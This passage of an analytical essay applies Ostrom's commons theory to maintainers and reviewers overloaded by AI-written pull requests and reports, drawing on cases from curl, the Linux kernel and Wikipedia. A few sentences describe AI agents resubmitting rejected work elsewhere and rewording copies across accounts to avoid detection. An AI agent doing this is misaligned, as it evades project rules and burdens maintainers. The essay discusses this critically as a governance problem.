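| 5. Limit on quantity | None found | Daily limit per user |
| 6. Reward for submitting | No payment; possibly credit | None found |
| 7. Can the community identify AI work without disclosure? | Not reliably | Yes, for this tool |
| 8. Sanction applied in the past six months | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
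| 9. Who can change the rules | Maintainers | Editors |
| 10. Time from first complaint to rule | Depends on which complaint | At most ten months |

Curl might be one case or two, because baseless reports and accurate ones overloaded it at different times. If the outcome period ended in February, curl might look like a success, but by April it looked like a failure. Cox and colleagues split a community into two cases when important changes separated two periods. Doing that here would count the same maintainers twice, so it seems better to treat curl as a single case with two dated problems, which would need two answers in the last row.

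The evidence for curl's outcomes is also a problem. Reports are private when they arrive, and the account of the overload comes from the project's lead developer, who helped make the rule. He may be right, but a researcher would need the dates of reports and responses to check.

Korean Wikipedia has better records, but its community is harder to define. It could be the 55 people who used the tool, all of whom are subject to the daily limit. It could also be all editors, in which case most of the people who do the checking never used the tool. The codebook's definition includes both groups, so coders would have to record them separately. Editors had introduced the daily limit only six days before 1 March, so a simple "yes" would not show how new it was.

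Neither case has a baseline without AI. Korean editors had the translation tool for most of the period from March to August 2025, and curl was already receiving AI-written reports. The codebook can therefore measure whether things got better or worse under the 2026 rules, but not the full effect of AI.

Coders must not turn the "not mentioned" answers on sanctions into "no". They should keep "absent", "not mentioned" and "does not apply" separate, and attach the passage that supports each answer. That wouldn't recover missing information, but it would prevent a later analyst from treating a missing mention of sanctions as evidence that there were none.

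Both cases are well known because something went wrong, so a fair comparison also needs cases chosen regardless of outcome. The 281 policies that Hora and colleagues collected would be convenient, but they leave out projects without a policy. A random sample of 200 from the repositories that Raskin and colleagues searched would include only one or two of the 76 with labelled slop. A researcher could instead take all 76, draw a few hundred of the others at random, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

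### Whether language models can do the coding

Having three coders read each of several hundred projects would take a long time, so researchers will want to use language models. Recent studies discussed earlier show some of the risks. In the study of online discussions by Baltes and colleagues, the person checking Claude Code's labels changed 234 of them. Seeing the labels may have made them easier to accept, so independent coding might have produced more disagreements. Robles and German also had to check all of their model's policy classifications by hand.

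These results support using a model for a first draft of the coding that people then check. They are weak evidence about more difficult coding, since a forum post is much shorter than a case history and a policy usually states its rule outright. Human coders agreed least where they had to infer an answer from scattered details, and models may well have the same difficulty. In famous cases, a model may also report monitoring that the supplied text doesn't mention, because its training data included Ostrom's conclusions from *Governing the Commons*.

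A second run of the same model can't replace a second coder, because both runs may make the same mistake. Their agreement measures consistency, not accuracy. A better test is to compare the model's answers with those of people who coded a random sample without seeing them, and to report the result for each variable.

Even a model that seems accurate can distort a comparison. Suppose 10 per cent of projects limit the number of contributions. A model detects 90 per cent of these limits and wrongly reports a limit in 10 per cent of the other projects. Of every 100 projects, it correctly labels nine as having a limit and wrongly labels nine more, so half of the projects in its "limit" group have no limit. If a limit really shortens the wait for review by ten days, the measured difference between the two groups will be only about five days. Researchers can correct for this if they have measured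 the model's error rates on a hand-coded sample.

Using AI to measure AI's effects can also build the conclusion into the measurement. For example, Han and colleagues used an AI system's labels to show that basic questions had become rarer on Stack Overflow. If the system tends to label a question "basic" when AI can easily answer it, some of that result follows from the labeling. Their separate measure of code complexity reduces this concern.

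The same danger arises if a model rates the quality of AI-written contributions, since it may give higher ratings to work that resembles its own. A newer version may also rate the same work differently, and a researcher could mistake that for a change in the contributions. Using one version throughout would prevent that mistake but not the bias toward similar work. For the proposed codebook, a model could search for rules and their dates, while the outcomes would come from timestamps and counts of people.

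## The case against one remedy for every setting

In *Going beyond panaceas*, Ostrom, Janssen and Anderies (2007) warn against "panaceas", by which they mean a single type of governance, such as government ownership, private property or community control, applied to all environmental problems. Meinzen-Dick (2007), in *Beyond panaceas in water institutions*, describes 50 years in which water policies alternately favoured the state, user groups and markets. Each approach worked in some places and failed in others, especially when policymakers applied it across too many countries and conditions. Similarly, if a comparison of several hundred software projects found that most of those with a limit on pull requests had shorter queues, that would not be enough reason to recommend a limit to every project.

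### Three remedies that each work somewhere

*Institutions and the Environment* (Ostrom 2008) collects successes and failures for all three remedies. The forests in Guatemala's Tikal National Park, which has plenty of money from tourists' fees, are in excellent condition. Two nearby national parks in the same ecological zone and under the same institutional structure suffer severe illegal harvesting. A comparison of 76 government-owned parks with 87 forests under various kinds of ownership found no statistical difference in their condition.

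Private rights have also had mixed results. In British Columbia, the government limited the vessels, equipment and total catch in a trawl fishery, but massive overfishing still forced it to close the fishery in 1995. The fishery reopened with tradable quotas and with observers on board to record every catch. Ostrom credits both the quotas and the observers, and complains that scholars who recommend quotas rarely mention monitoring. Iceland's quotas seem to have prevented the collapse of many species but did less for cod.

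Some communities have managed fisheries and forests well, while others have excluded their poorest members from the benefits. When donors used a simple blueprint to hand over control, local elites sometimes captured the gains.

In *A diagnostic approach for going beyond panaceas*, Ostrom (2007) traces the problem to models whose assumptions people forget. Hardin's model, for instance, assumes a pasture with no governance, where many herders decide alone and maximise short-term gain. Ostrom accepts his prediction where these assumptions hold, as with fishing fleets that exhaust one coast and move to the next. She rejects it for Maine's lobster fishers, who have lived in the same harbours for generations. An analyst therefore has to find out which assumptions hold before choosing a remedy.

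### Diagnosis as a sequence of questions

Ostrom's first step is to identify a clear question. She then cites six steps that Carlsson and Berkes proposed for resources that governments and users manage together. The questions below adapt those steps to the Linux security list, where the starting question is why maintainers can't keep up with reports of real bugs.

1. What is the system? It consists of the private list, the people who report to it and the maintainers who read it.
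2. Which tasks and problems matter most? Maintainers have to assess each report, and many reports describe bugs that someone has already reported or fixed.
3. Who takes part in solving the problem? Maintainers and researchers do, and the companies that make the AI tools could.
4. How do other places and levels affect it? Researchers who may not know each other run the same tools on the same code.
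5. What do people need to be able to do? Researchers need a way to find out whether a bug is already known.
6. What should change? Researchers could test the newest kernel first, or the list could show them existing reports.

Diagnosis is useful here partly because it rules out some remedies. Banning AI would lose reports of real bugs. Disclosure wouldn't make a duplicate any quicker to recognise. A person who checked a report before sending it could confirm that the bug was real without knowing that it had already been reported. An auditor might find nothing wrong with the tools.

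### Four remedies for AI delegation

Those four remedies may still work elsewhere. The conditions below apply Ostrom's approach to AI delegation and are not her findings.

| Remedy | Should work if | Should fail if |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Someone can detect or block the banned act, and the community can do without the good work it also excludes | People can hide the act, or the excluded work is valuable |
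| Mandatory disclosure | The mark is hard to remove, and people know what to do when they see it | The person who must disclose gains by hiding, or the information changes nothing |
| Human in the loop | The person has the time, skill and authority to refuse | Work arrives faster than the person can judge it |
| Outside audit or licensing | Inspectors observe conduct directly and count the total load | Inspectors rely on self-reports, or people can choose an easier standard |

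Maine's lobster fishery has tried both a ban and a marking rule. In the 1870s the state banned harvesting females carrying eggs, which are visible on their undersides. Many fishers scrubbed off the eggs and sold the lobsters. Later, the state bought back females of bearing age from dealers, and a warden punched a hole in each tail so that anyone who sold the lobster could be prosecuted. In 1948 a V-shaped notch, which lasts for two or three moults, replaced the hole. Fishers soon began notching egg-bearing females themselves and refusing to sell those that others had notched. Fishers could punish violators by destroying their traps.

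The notch probably works partly because the fisher who makes it is usually not the one who later has to give up a sale. With AI disclosure, the contributor who discloses is also the one who stands to lose by it, and can remove the disclosure as easily as a fisher can remove the eggs. Some SymPy contributors delete the disclosure question. The automatic tags on Korean Wikipedia are more like the notch, and they helped editors see the backlog and agree on a limit. Ostrom also warns that remedies can interact badly, as medicines do. For example, a project that requires disclosure and then closes disclosed work unread gives contributors a reason to lie.

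A ban is easier to enforce when it targets something visible. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (Zhou and Ianchenko, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted bugs to the Linux kernel. In 2021 the kernel's leaders banned everyone with a university email address and decided to reverse all the university's earlier patches. Maintainers could easily recognise the address, though the ban also covered people who had done nothing wrong. AI use often leaves no such sign, and hundreds of ICML reviewers broke a ban they had accepted.

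The kernel provides evidence both for and against relying on human review. A maintainer must approve every patch before it reaches the main branch, and this has remained workable for a very large project. But the security list also depends on people reading what arrives, and it became nearly unmanageable in May 2026. The difference may be that maintainers can safely leave a patch waiting, whereas an unread report may describe a flaw that attackers can use. For example, a team with 40 hours a week could spend 30 minutes on each of 80 reports but only three minutes on each of 800, and it would comply with a law requiring human review in both cases.

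The observers in British Columbia are the best example of outside audit because they see the catch themselves. The Basel Convention, a treaty on shipments of hazardous waste, relies instead on countries' own reports, and Zhou and Ianchenko cite a finding that over half of its members failed to submit harmonised statistics in 2013. In the United States, a dispute over a recycling standard led one organisation to create a rival certificate with incompatible rules on exports.

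These cases don't show that audits would protect reviewers from AI-written work. Even if an auditor certified every coding agent as safe and obedient, the agents could still send more pull requests than anyone can read. A licence would have to limit the total number of pull requests, and someone would have to count them reliably. British Columbia had catch limits before 1995, but fishers underreported their catch.

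### Have the design principles become a panacea?

Ostrom's eight design principles are more common among successes than failures, but that doesn't make them a recipe. Baltes and colleagues nevertheless turn each one into advice for people who develop software, manage teams or teach programming:

| Principle | Advice |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Tools record by default what a model produced and what a person edited; teachers specify which tasks students must do unaided |
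| Rules that fit | Team leads measure review effort, defects and rework instead of the volume of output |
| Collective choice | Teams decide when to use AI, rather than having managers require it |
| Monitoring | Tools flag risky changes, such as edits to tests, and present output in parts that reviewers can inspect |
| Graduated sanctions | A first offender explains the code line by line; repeat offenders lose the right to merge changes |
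| Conflict resolution | Written rules establish when a reviewer may refuse a pull request and who must deal with faults in AI-written code |
| Right to organise | Projects and universities set their own AI policies |
| Nested enterprises | Tool developers, team leads, senior managers and educators act together |

Much of this is sensible, but Ostrom's evidence supports only some of it. Her boundary principle is about defining who may use a resource and where the resource ends. A record of which lines a model wrote defines neither, so the success of irrigation systems with clear boundaries is no evidence that such records will help. Four professions acting together also differ from several layers of organisation, each with its own responsibilities.

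The advice on sanctions also depends on the setting. In a company, a line-by-line explanation takes the careless developer time and may teach them something. In an open-source project, it would take a maintainer's time for a stranger who may never return, and strangers have no merge privileges to lose. Baltes and colleagues partly allow for this by advising open-source maintainers to close inadequate pull requests instead of helping to improve them.

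Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, classifies institutions along two axes. One lists five resources on which AI depends: data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. The other lists eight governance functions based on Ostrom's principles. The taxonomy can describe an institution, such as a data cooperative whose members jointly control their data, by which of the 40 combinations it covers. Applied to AI, the monitoring principle means that people can audit where data came from, how models behave, and how much computing power and energy the models use.

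One can classify an institution this way without claiming that all eight functions are necessary. But the taxonomy also includes a "maturity matrix", and if maturity means performing more of the functions, the principles become a standard that every institution should meet. The taxonomy mostly covers the resources people use to build AI, rather than those that AI delegation depletes. Its closest connection to reviewer attention is the point that documenting and maintaining a dataset takes scarce labour. Garrido-Merchán acknowledges that collective governance has its own problems, including free-riding and a shortage of computing power.

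### The Linux kernel and electronic waste

Zhou and Ianchenko extend Ostrom's eight principles to "negative commons", meaning shared stocks that people want to reduce. In the kernel, the stock is faulty or malicious code, and in electronic waste it is the discarded equipment that people handle unsafely or trade illegally. Zhou and Ianchenko examine whether each system follows the principles, both in its overall design and in local practice, and whether the principles contribute to success.

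For waste, the researchers narrowed 625 search results to ten articles that they thought best represented different local approaches. For Linux, they took the 60 most recent email threads in which a maintainer used a formal tag to reject a patch, then dropped seven about old rejections. The remaining 53 dated from February to December 2025. In 22 of these, the maintainer suggested a fix. In 12, the researchers coded the rejection as a response to bad faith, and in four the contributor persuaded the maintainer to change the decision.

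Zhou and Ianchenko find strong evidence of all eight principles in the kernel. The Basel Convention falls short of them, particularly on monitoring, sanctions and links between levels. Some local waste schemes did better. In Brazil, waste cooperatives negotiated prices and transport directly with buyers, and compliance was higher than under international rules. In China and Ghana, governments tried to move recycling into expensive formal facilities, which drove the trade underground.

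The study concludes that policymakers should prioritise Ostrom's principles when designing institutions for negative commons. Two cases can't support such a general recommendation. The kernel's maintainers control the only way into the main branch, while waste can cross many borders, and this difference alone could explain much of the contrast. The comparison among waste schemes is more informative because the resource is similar, but there are only one or two articles on most of the countries.

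The evidence of success is also weak. Rejected patches don't show how many bugs got through. The kernel runs on most servers, which shows that it is popular and useful but not how well its reviewers catch faults. Zhou and Ianchenko acknowledge that they didn't measure either system's total effect. Only one researcher coded each thread, so there is no check on consistency, and the coding was generous. For example, Zhou and Ianchenko count rejections of out-of-scope patches as evidence that rules fit local conditions, a test that almost any organisation that turns down unsuitable work could pass.

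### Objections to diagnosis

Diagnosis takes time, and the problem can get worse in the meantime. In one of Ostrom's own examples, fishers from elsewhere depleted the green sea urchins along the Maine coast in the 1980s before local fishers or officials took much notice. If a project's slop pull requests double in less than two months, a careful study of the problem may be out of date by the time it is finished.

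Regulators also need a default, because they write one rule for thousands of projects they will never study, and people can't act on "it depends." A ban or a disclosure requirement may be crude, but people can understand it and prepare for it.

With a long list of variables, people can also explain away any result. If a limit on pull requests fails, its supporters can blame weak leadership or an unpredictable workload. A related complaint is that nobody could measure so many variables. Ostrom replies that researchers need a detailed variable only when it belongs to a broader one they expect to matter. This shortens the list, but doesn't stop someone from choosing the variable after seeing the result. Even a short list can require data that researchers don't have. Ostrom cites a review of community forestry that could use only 31 of 110 case studies, because many of the others lacked basic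 information.

The best reply is that diagnosis can produce conditional rules. Ostrom and Cox (2010), in *Moving beyond panaceas*, expect it to lead to more responsible prescriptions, so it needn't end with a description. A software project could adopt this rule before its queue grows:

- If most of the extra submissions are invalid, require evidence such as a test that fails on the old code.
- If most are valid duplicates, show contributors what others have already reported.
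- If most are valid and new, recruit reviewers or limit the number of submissions.
- Until maintainers know which applies, limit each person to two open submissions for 60 days.

The last line provides a default, so maintainers can act at once. A random sample of 100 submissions would then let them estimate the share of each kind to within about ten percentage points. The rule can also turn out wrong. If most submissions are invalid and requiring a test doesn't reduce the load, that part of the rule has failed, and the maintainers can't explain the failure by a variable they never mentioned.

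This answers the objections fairly well for a single project, but less well when the harm can move to other projects. A well-chosen demand for evidence, like a deposit, may only send careless contributors elsewhere. Fishing fleets that move between coasts create the same difficulty, and Ostrom endorses the view that no single approach can stop them, so institutions at several levels have to act.

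But Hardin's assumptions fit one-time contributors much better than regular ones. People who send a single pull request and leave are numerous, decide separately, and have little stake in the project's future. For them, diagnosis may support something quite close to a general remedy, such as a limit that only the owner of a hosting site could impose across the whole site and that individual projects could relax.

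## Mismatches of space, time and function

A single project can't limit submissions across a whole hosting site, because it controls only its own repositories. Cumming, Cumming and Redman (2006) call this kind of problem a scale mismatch. It occurs when the organisation responsible for a resource works on a different scale from the resource, and the difference disrupts the system, makes it inefficient or causes it to lose something important. The mismatch may be in space, time or function.

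In a spatial mismatch, an institution covers the wrong area. *“Generality of mis-fit”?* (Keskitalo, Horstkotte and colleagues, 2016) describes one in the Swedish county of Norrbotten, where reindeer graze in commercially managed forests. The median forest stand covers 5 hectares, but the median area that reindeer favour for activities such as grazing and calving covers 2,197 hectares. Someone who decides when to log one stand controls only a tiny part of the land a herd needs.

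In a temporal mismatch, the institution works at the wrong speed. SARAS Institute's *Scale mismatches in social-ecological systems* gives the example of managing elephants, which breed slowly and need consistent policies for longer than the five or six years between elections. Institutions can also be too slow, as when an invasive species spreads faster than managers can respond.

In a functional mismatch, the institution lacks something the problem requires. Cumming (2022), in *A mechanistic framework for social–ecological mismatches*, gives the example of institutions with no response to fire or flood. He argues that the existing categories describe mismatches without explaining how they arise. He looks for causes in the links of the robustness framework, such as users demanding what providers can't supply, and attributes much of the problem to the growing extent and intensity of human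 demands. AI agents, which the article doesn't discuss, similarly increase what contributors can demand of reviewers.

### The same mismatches in AI delegation

A software project or journal can set rules only for the contributions it receives, but the same few AI models write contributions to thousands of projects and journals. Suppose a model tends to report bugs without checking whether anyone has already reported them. Each project can publish an instruction to check first, but agents may not read it. The model's provider could change this behavior everywhere with one update, but no project can require it to. A provider's update can also apply too widely. One that makes agents send fewer pull requests would help an overloaded project but hurt a small one that wants more contributors.

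The temporal mismatch is that the volume of slop and the models that produce it can change faster than a project's rules. In early 2026, labelled slop pull requests doubled faster than SymPy or LLVM could agree on an AI policy. Models can also change abruptly, because a provider can switch many users to a new version on the same day. If a provider released a version every four months, a six-month policy discussion would span one or two releases. A rule that relied on a weakness of current models, such as their tendency to invent function names, might be out of date by the time the project adopted it.

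But a project can also react too quickly. Training an experienced reviewer may take years, so a project that stops mentoring newcomers whenever a new model seems able to replace them may later have too few reviewers. This is closer to the elephant problem than to the invasive species problem.

An example of the functional mismatch is an agent's accurate report of a bug that someone else reported a week earlier. A copyright lawyer would find no copied code, a safety evaluator would find that the agent obeyed its user and did nothing dangerous, and a quality check would confirm that the bug is real. A maintainer would still have to spend half an hour discovering that the report is a duplicate. These checks, like most provisions in written AI policies, cover a single contribution or model rather than the number of contributions that arrive.

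This gap is probably not a problem of scale. Cumming wants to separate differences in size, extent and speed from other kinds of poor fit, such as a conservation project that shares its proceeds unfairly. Even a copyright office with worldwide authority and same-day decisions would not help reviewers. Someone has to measure and limit their load, and making the existing bodies larger or faster doesn't give anyone that job.

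### Differences in scale that may do no harm

Keskitalo and colleagues argue that misfit is the norm in social-ecological systems. Different users need different scales, so an arrangement that suits forestry may not suit reindeer herding on the same land. If they are right, an analyst can find a mismatch almost anywhere, so finding one proves little. The 2006 definition partly avoids this problem because it requires evidence of damage as well as a difference in scale.

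A difference in scale may even be useful. Cumming and Dobbs (2020), in *Quantifying Social-Ecological Scale Mismatches Suggests People Should Be Managed at Broader Scales*, examined 10,030 permissions for activities in Australia's Great Barrier Reef Marine Park. About 72 per cent fell into a group with a median area of roughly 16 square kilometres, and the rest into a group with a median of about 99,000, nearly a third of the park. Both medians are far larger than that of the reef features and other marine habitats, which is less than half a square kilometre, yet the park is well managed by most accounts.

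Cumming and Dobbs suggest that broad permissions let people adapt. For example, a researcher with permission to search several reefs for a particular sponge can stop once they find it. But the study didn't compare results under broad and narrow permissions, and it left out larger ecological processes such as ocean currents and whale movements. Cumming and Dobbs acknowledge that flexibility can allow overexploitation. Their evidence casts doubt on the idea that rules should always match the scale of the resource, but it doesn't establish that broader rules work better.

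Applied to software, this makes it easier to defend a site-wide limit on pull requests that individual projects could relax.

### What Ostrom's cases had that digital settings often lack

In many cases in *Governing the Commons*, roughly the same people used the resource, maintained it, made the rules and enforced them. This overlap matters because people who overuse their own resource suffer the consequences and can change the rules in response. McGinnis finds groups this isolated hard to imagine in most sectors of a modern economy.

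Hull, Tuanmu and Liu (2015), in *Synthesis of human-nature feedbacks*, call a feedback tight if the effects of an act return quickly to their source, and loose if they return after a long delay. Distance or an institutional barrier can cause the delay. One study they discuss found that landowners who had experienced periodic fires were more likely to take effective steps to reduce the fuel on their land. A contributor gets a patch from an AI agent within minutes, but the review queue grows and maintainers quit much later. Someone who contributes once and leaves may never learn about either.

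Digital users can also be anonymous, copied or absent. Maintainers can't increase the penalty for a second offence if they don't recognise the offender. An operator can run a hundred copies of an agent, and banning one doesn't affect how the others behave unless the operator changes their instructions. A user may not know that their agent has contacted a project, in which case a polite request to stop won't reach them.

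Anonymity predates AI, and communities such as Wikipedia have long experience with it. Sudden changes across many communities are less familiar. A model update can change how agents behave in thousands of projects before any project has seen the effects. A new kind of fishing net could also spread to many villages, but they would get it at different times and could learn from one another.

### A rejected contribution that goes elsewhere

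Displacement between communities is a good test of whether researchers can adapt the frameworks to these conditions. Most patches fit only the code they were written for, but a contributor's agent might write a small date-reading function that would fit several libraries. If the first project rejects the pull request, the agent might change a few names and submit the function to the next project.

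If each project independently accepts it with probability $p$, and the contributor gives up after $m$ attempts, the expected number of reviews is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^m}{p}$$

If each project has a 10 per cent chance of accepting the function and it gets at most ten attempts, it takes 6.5 reviews on average and has a 65 per cent chance of being accepted somewhere, even though any one project would probably reject it. These numbers are invented, and good evidence of such displacement in software is scarce. Crabby-rathbun sent SymPy a pull request within about a day of matplotlib's refusal, but its job was to contribute to scientific software generally, so it might have sent the request anyway.

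The problem can be represented as linked action situations, in which the outcome of one situation helps determine the conditions of another. *Networks of Adjacent Action Situations in Polycentric Governance* (McGinnis, 2011) uses them to model complex policy networks. In this example, the first project's refusal adds a pull request to the second project's queue. Kimmich, Ehlers and colleagues identify disconnects between situations as a key theme in research on such networks. The example also contains a disconnect, because the second project's reviewers don't know what the first project's reviewers have already found.

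This diagnosis is useful, but the network is hard to draw. An irrigation system has a fairly stable set of related situations, such as the village meeting and the local court. An agent can choose from thousands of projects and choose differently each time. The analyst could instead treat the whole hosting site as one action situation in which contributors pick a project. That would make displacement visible but lose detail about each project's rules.

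Polycentric governance is a proposal to have many centres make decisions. These centres are formally independent but affect each other, and their authority often overlaps. In the example, projects could share records of the pull requests they close. After the first project refuses the function, the contributor's remaining attempts would take about six more reviews on average, and a shared record could make most of those reviews much shorter. Projects already adjust to each other informally. For example, SymPy contributors recognised crabby-rathbun's account, and SciPy adapted SymPy's policy.

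But the first project has to spend time writing the record, while other projects get most of the benefit. Keskitalo and colleagues list free-riding and limited accountability among the criticisms of polycentric governance, and both apply here. A shared record could also be unfair, because the first project may have refused the function when it already had a similar one, while the second may need it. Recording the reason would reduce this risk but take more of the first project's time. A hosting site could do some of the work by automatically linking similar pull requests.

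The general evidence for polycentric governance is also limited. McGinnis proposes leaving order out of its definition, because nobody can assume that independent centres will produce an orderly result. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, 2023) finds that most studies cover only a brief period, so little is known about long-term effects.

Research on telecoupling focuses on the connections between distant systems. *Governing global telecoupling toward environmental sustainability* (Newig, Challies and colleagues, 2020) describes problems that arise from specific links between distant regions, such as commodity chains and flows of waste, and distinguishes them from global commons and from local problems that add up. Such links can hide damage from the people who cause it. Cumming notes that global supply networks can help communities through a regional drought while making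 people much less aware of environmental harm elsewhere.

The link in the example runs through the contributor's account and the hosting site. The site could delay a nearly identical resubmission or ask the contributor to explain what has changed. This seems more practical than asking every project to monitor all the others, but a patch is harder to track than a shipment of timber. An agent can send copies to ten projects at once, through different accounts, and reword each one to avoid detection. Telecoupling also covers only part of the aggregation problem, because a model update can affect projects that have no contributors in common.

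### What more variables can and cannot repair

Analysts can address many of these difficulties by adding detail to the frameworks. The first diagrams of the SES framework seemed to allow only one resource system, one governance system and one set of users. *Building a Program for Institutional Analysis of Social-Ecological Systems*, an early draft by McGinnis (2010), describes revisions that allow several of each, connect multiple action situations, and replace "users" with the broader term "actors". For AI delegation, an analyst could add the hosting site, the model, the number of agents per operator, and how often contributors return.

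Those variables make the description more accurate, but they don't replace the conditions that Ostrom's explanations relied on. If contributors rarely return, an analyst can record "low" for repeated contact, but then has less reason to expect trust or reputation to restrain those contributors.

Adding variables also doesn't fix comparisons between projects that affect each other. Suppose 100 projects adopt a limit and 100 similar projects don't, and each was receiving 100 pull requests a month. The limit turns away 40 at each project that adopts it, and 30 of those go to a project without one. Projects with limits would then receive 60 pull requests each and the others 130, an apparent effect of 70. But each limit reduced its own project's load by 40 and the total load by only 10. Comparing whole groups of projects, such as all the scientific libraries in one programming language with those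 in another, would give a better estimate if contributors rarely moved between the groups.

A shared model causes a different problem, even when no contribution moves. If many projects receive work from the same model, their queues may rise and fall together, so each extra project provides less new evidence. A standard formula gives the number of independent cases that would provide as much information about the average outcome:

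$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of projects, $k$ is the number that share each model, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two projects with the same model. With 200 projects divided equally among four models and a correlation of 0.1, the sample is equivalent to about 34 independent cases. With 2,000 projects it is equivalent to about 39, and adding more projects cannot raise this above 40. Real projects receive work from several models, so they would not divide so neatly into groups.

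Ostrom's cases were not perfectly independent either, since villages can share a government or a market. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing projects whose contributors mostly use the same model, then comparing those that have a given rule with those that don't. Much of the model's shared effect then cancels out. Researchers need to know which model contributors used, and disclosure rules don't always require contributors to name it.

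The loss of independence can also change what a rule achieves. Suppose all ten projects in the date example used the same AI reviewer, which always gave the same verdict on the same code. Submitting the function to more projects would then not help, and its chance of being accepted by at least one would fall from 65 to 10 per cent, but the projects would also share the reviewer's mistakes.

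## Power and the critique from political ecology

If several software projects rely on the same AI reviewer, its mistakes affect all of them, but their maintainers may have had little say in choosing it. Political ecologists, who study how power shapes people's relations with their environment, ask who makes such choices and who gains from them. Their main criticism of Ostrom's tradition is that institutional analysis is better at explaining how rules work than who gets to make them and who benefits.

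Agrawal and colleagues report that critics raised politics, culture and justice almost from the beginning of research on the commons. Ostrom responded by adding many more variables, which led to the SES framework. Later research found that inequality tends to harm commons, and that women often have less access to resources than men and face harsher penalties. Agrawal and colleagues also find that researchers have focused on whether institutions last. That focus can hide unfairness, since an irrigation system could survive for a century while the same families always got too little water.

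### Clement's two additions

Clement (2010), in *Analysing decentralised natural resource governance*, proposed a "politicised" version of the IAD framework to help explain why natural resource policies often fail to achieve what their makers intended. The original framework can link national decisions to those of local users, but most commons research had looked only at local communities. Clement added two variables to Ostrom's three outside factors. The first is the political-economic context, which covers how power is distributed and whose interests a policy serves. The second is discourses, which are shared ways of describing a problem that make some responses seem legitimate and others unreasonable.

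*Conceptualising context in institutional reforms of land and natural resource management* (Clement and Amezaga, 2013) applies this version to land reform in the mountains of northern Vietnam. Many farmers there practised shifting cultivation, farming a plot for a time and then leaving it fallow while the soil recovered. From 1994 the government gave households long-term rights to "forestry land", a category that covers 75 per cent of the region. It expected these rights to reduce poverty.

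The reform halted much of the shifting cultivation, but several studies found that it made food less secure. The soil lost nutrients under shorter fallow periods, and some farmers gave up fields that had been their main source of cash. Better-off households often received the most accessible land, partly because the rules favoured people who could afford to plant trees.

An analyst using the original framework could have found much of what went wrong. The soil was poor and the slopes steep, individual plots conflicted with collective rules for grazing, and the reform ignored many ethnic groups' customs. The Communist Party's Central Executive Committee had made a very similar diagnosis in 1989, when it criticised the transfer of lowland models to the mountains, so ignorance of the uplands alone can't explain why the government repeated the mistake.

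Clement and Amezaga explain it with the two added variables. The state wanted to keep control of forests and border areas, and its subsidies went mostly to state forestry bodies rather than farmers. Officials and international lenders also described shifting cultivation as backward and destructive, so policymakers never considered that it might suit the land.

The 1989 document is good evidence that policymakers had the relevant information, but the evidence about their motives is weaker. Land rights had significantly improved livelihoods in the lowlands, so some officials may have sincerely expected the same result in the mountains.

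The added variables also led Clement and Amezaga to doubt a reform that fitted local conditions better. Laws passed in 2003 and 2004 let communities hold forestry land collectively. One official preferred collective holding because he had to talk only to the village head, which suggests that poorer villagers might have little influence. Clement and Amezaga predicted disappointing results for the poor, but it was too early to test this.

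### Institutions pieced together from custom

*The Critical Institutional Analysis and Development (CIAD) Framework* (Whaley, 2018) summarises a broader criticism by the development scholar Frances Cleaver. Ostrom's tradition emphasises people who deliberately design rules. Cleaver's "critical institutionalism" instead describes institutional bricolage, in which people piece institutions together, often without planning to, from the customs, relationships and sources of authority they already have. A new arrangement gains acceptance by resembling something familiar, so it often preserves existing inequalities. Researchers in this school study weddings, funerals and clubs as well as formal meetings, because people learn and negotiate norms in all of these settings.

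The Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" tag looks like bricolage in Cleaver's sense. Kernel developers already added named tags to their patches, and the new one extends that custom to AI. People who know the custom can use the tag easily, and it does not change the maintainers' authority. But SciPy's developers knowingly adapted SymPy's policy, so people can also deliberately design a rule from existing parts. Ostrom also studied unwritten norms and gradual change, so her disagreement with Cleaver is partly one of emphasis.

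Whaley acknowledges that critical institutionalists often produce rich descriptions that policymakers find hard to use. His framework keeps Clement's additions but drops the game theory behind Ostrom's framework. An analyst could use it to ask why a project considers a deposit on pull requests fair, but would still need something like the submission game to predict whom the deposit would deter.

### Kinds of power

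Whaley distinguishes visible, hidden and invisible power. In a software project, a maintainer who rejects a pull request uses visible power. Someone who keeps a proposal off the agenda uses hidden power. Invisible power works through ideas people take for granted, such as the belief that more code means more progress.

Bennett, Acton and colleagues (2018), in *Embracing conceptual diversity to integrate power and institutional analysis*, compare two views of where power comes from. Political economists look for it in fairly stable structures, such as markets and social classes, that determine who controls resources. Post-structuralists study how language and categories influence what people think and do. Bennett and colleagues also ask how institutions and power change each other. They cite studies in which eco-certification and fair trade, though meant to address the social and environmental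 damage of capitalist production, entrenched existing economic and political power.

In *Rethinking power and institutions in the shadows of neoliberalism*, Kashwan, MacLean and García-López (2019) object that development policy reformers promote market-based institutions for their efficiency and rarely account for the power that shapes them. These reforms produce winners and losers, although Kashwan and colleagues stress that citizens' groups also have power. In *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance*, Morrison, Adger and colleagues argue that different types of power affect how people set rules, define the issue and carry out policies. A system with many centres of decision-making can therefore still have unequal power among them.

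All three activities matter for AI delegation. GitHub influences rule-setting by deciding which settings projects can use, and maintainers influence how a policy works by choosing which pull requests to close. Calling submissions "slop" helps define overload as a problem of quality, which better models might solve, and draws attention away from quantity. Curl's maintainers had too much to read even when the reports were accurate.

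### What the original framework already covers

Ostrom's defenders can reply that analysts can already describe unequal control using her position, aggregation and payoff rules, and that studying her levels of choice involves asking who makes the rules. Her criteria for judging outcomes also include redistribution and accountability. In *An Institutional Framework for Policy Analysis and Design*, Polski and Ostrom present the framework as suitable for many kinds of political-economic situations.

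In the Vietnamese case, an analyst could record the preference for wealthier households as a boundary rule and the forestry subsidies as a payoff rule. The analyst could also treat national policymaking as an action situation in which officials have interests. The neglect of power is therefore partly due to how researchers have used the framework.

Options that nobody proposes are harder to study with the framework, because an analyst who codes rules, votes and disputes has nothing to code for them. At ICML, for example, reviewers could express a preference between a ban on LLMs and a more permissive policy, but the organisers had written both. The choice didn't include reducing the number of papers each person had to review.

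An option may be missing because people don't want it or expect it to fail, so its absence doesn't prove that someone suppressed it. Better evidence of suppression would be that somebody raised the option and others blocked it, that people support it in private but not in public, or that similar communities have adopted it. Without such evidence, "invisible power" can explain any outcome, which is also a weakness of long lists of variables.

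### A company that set out to double its output

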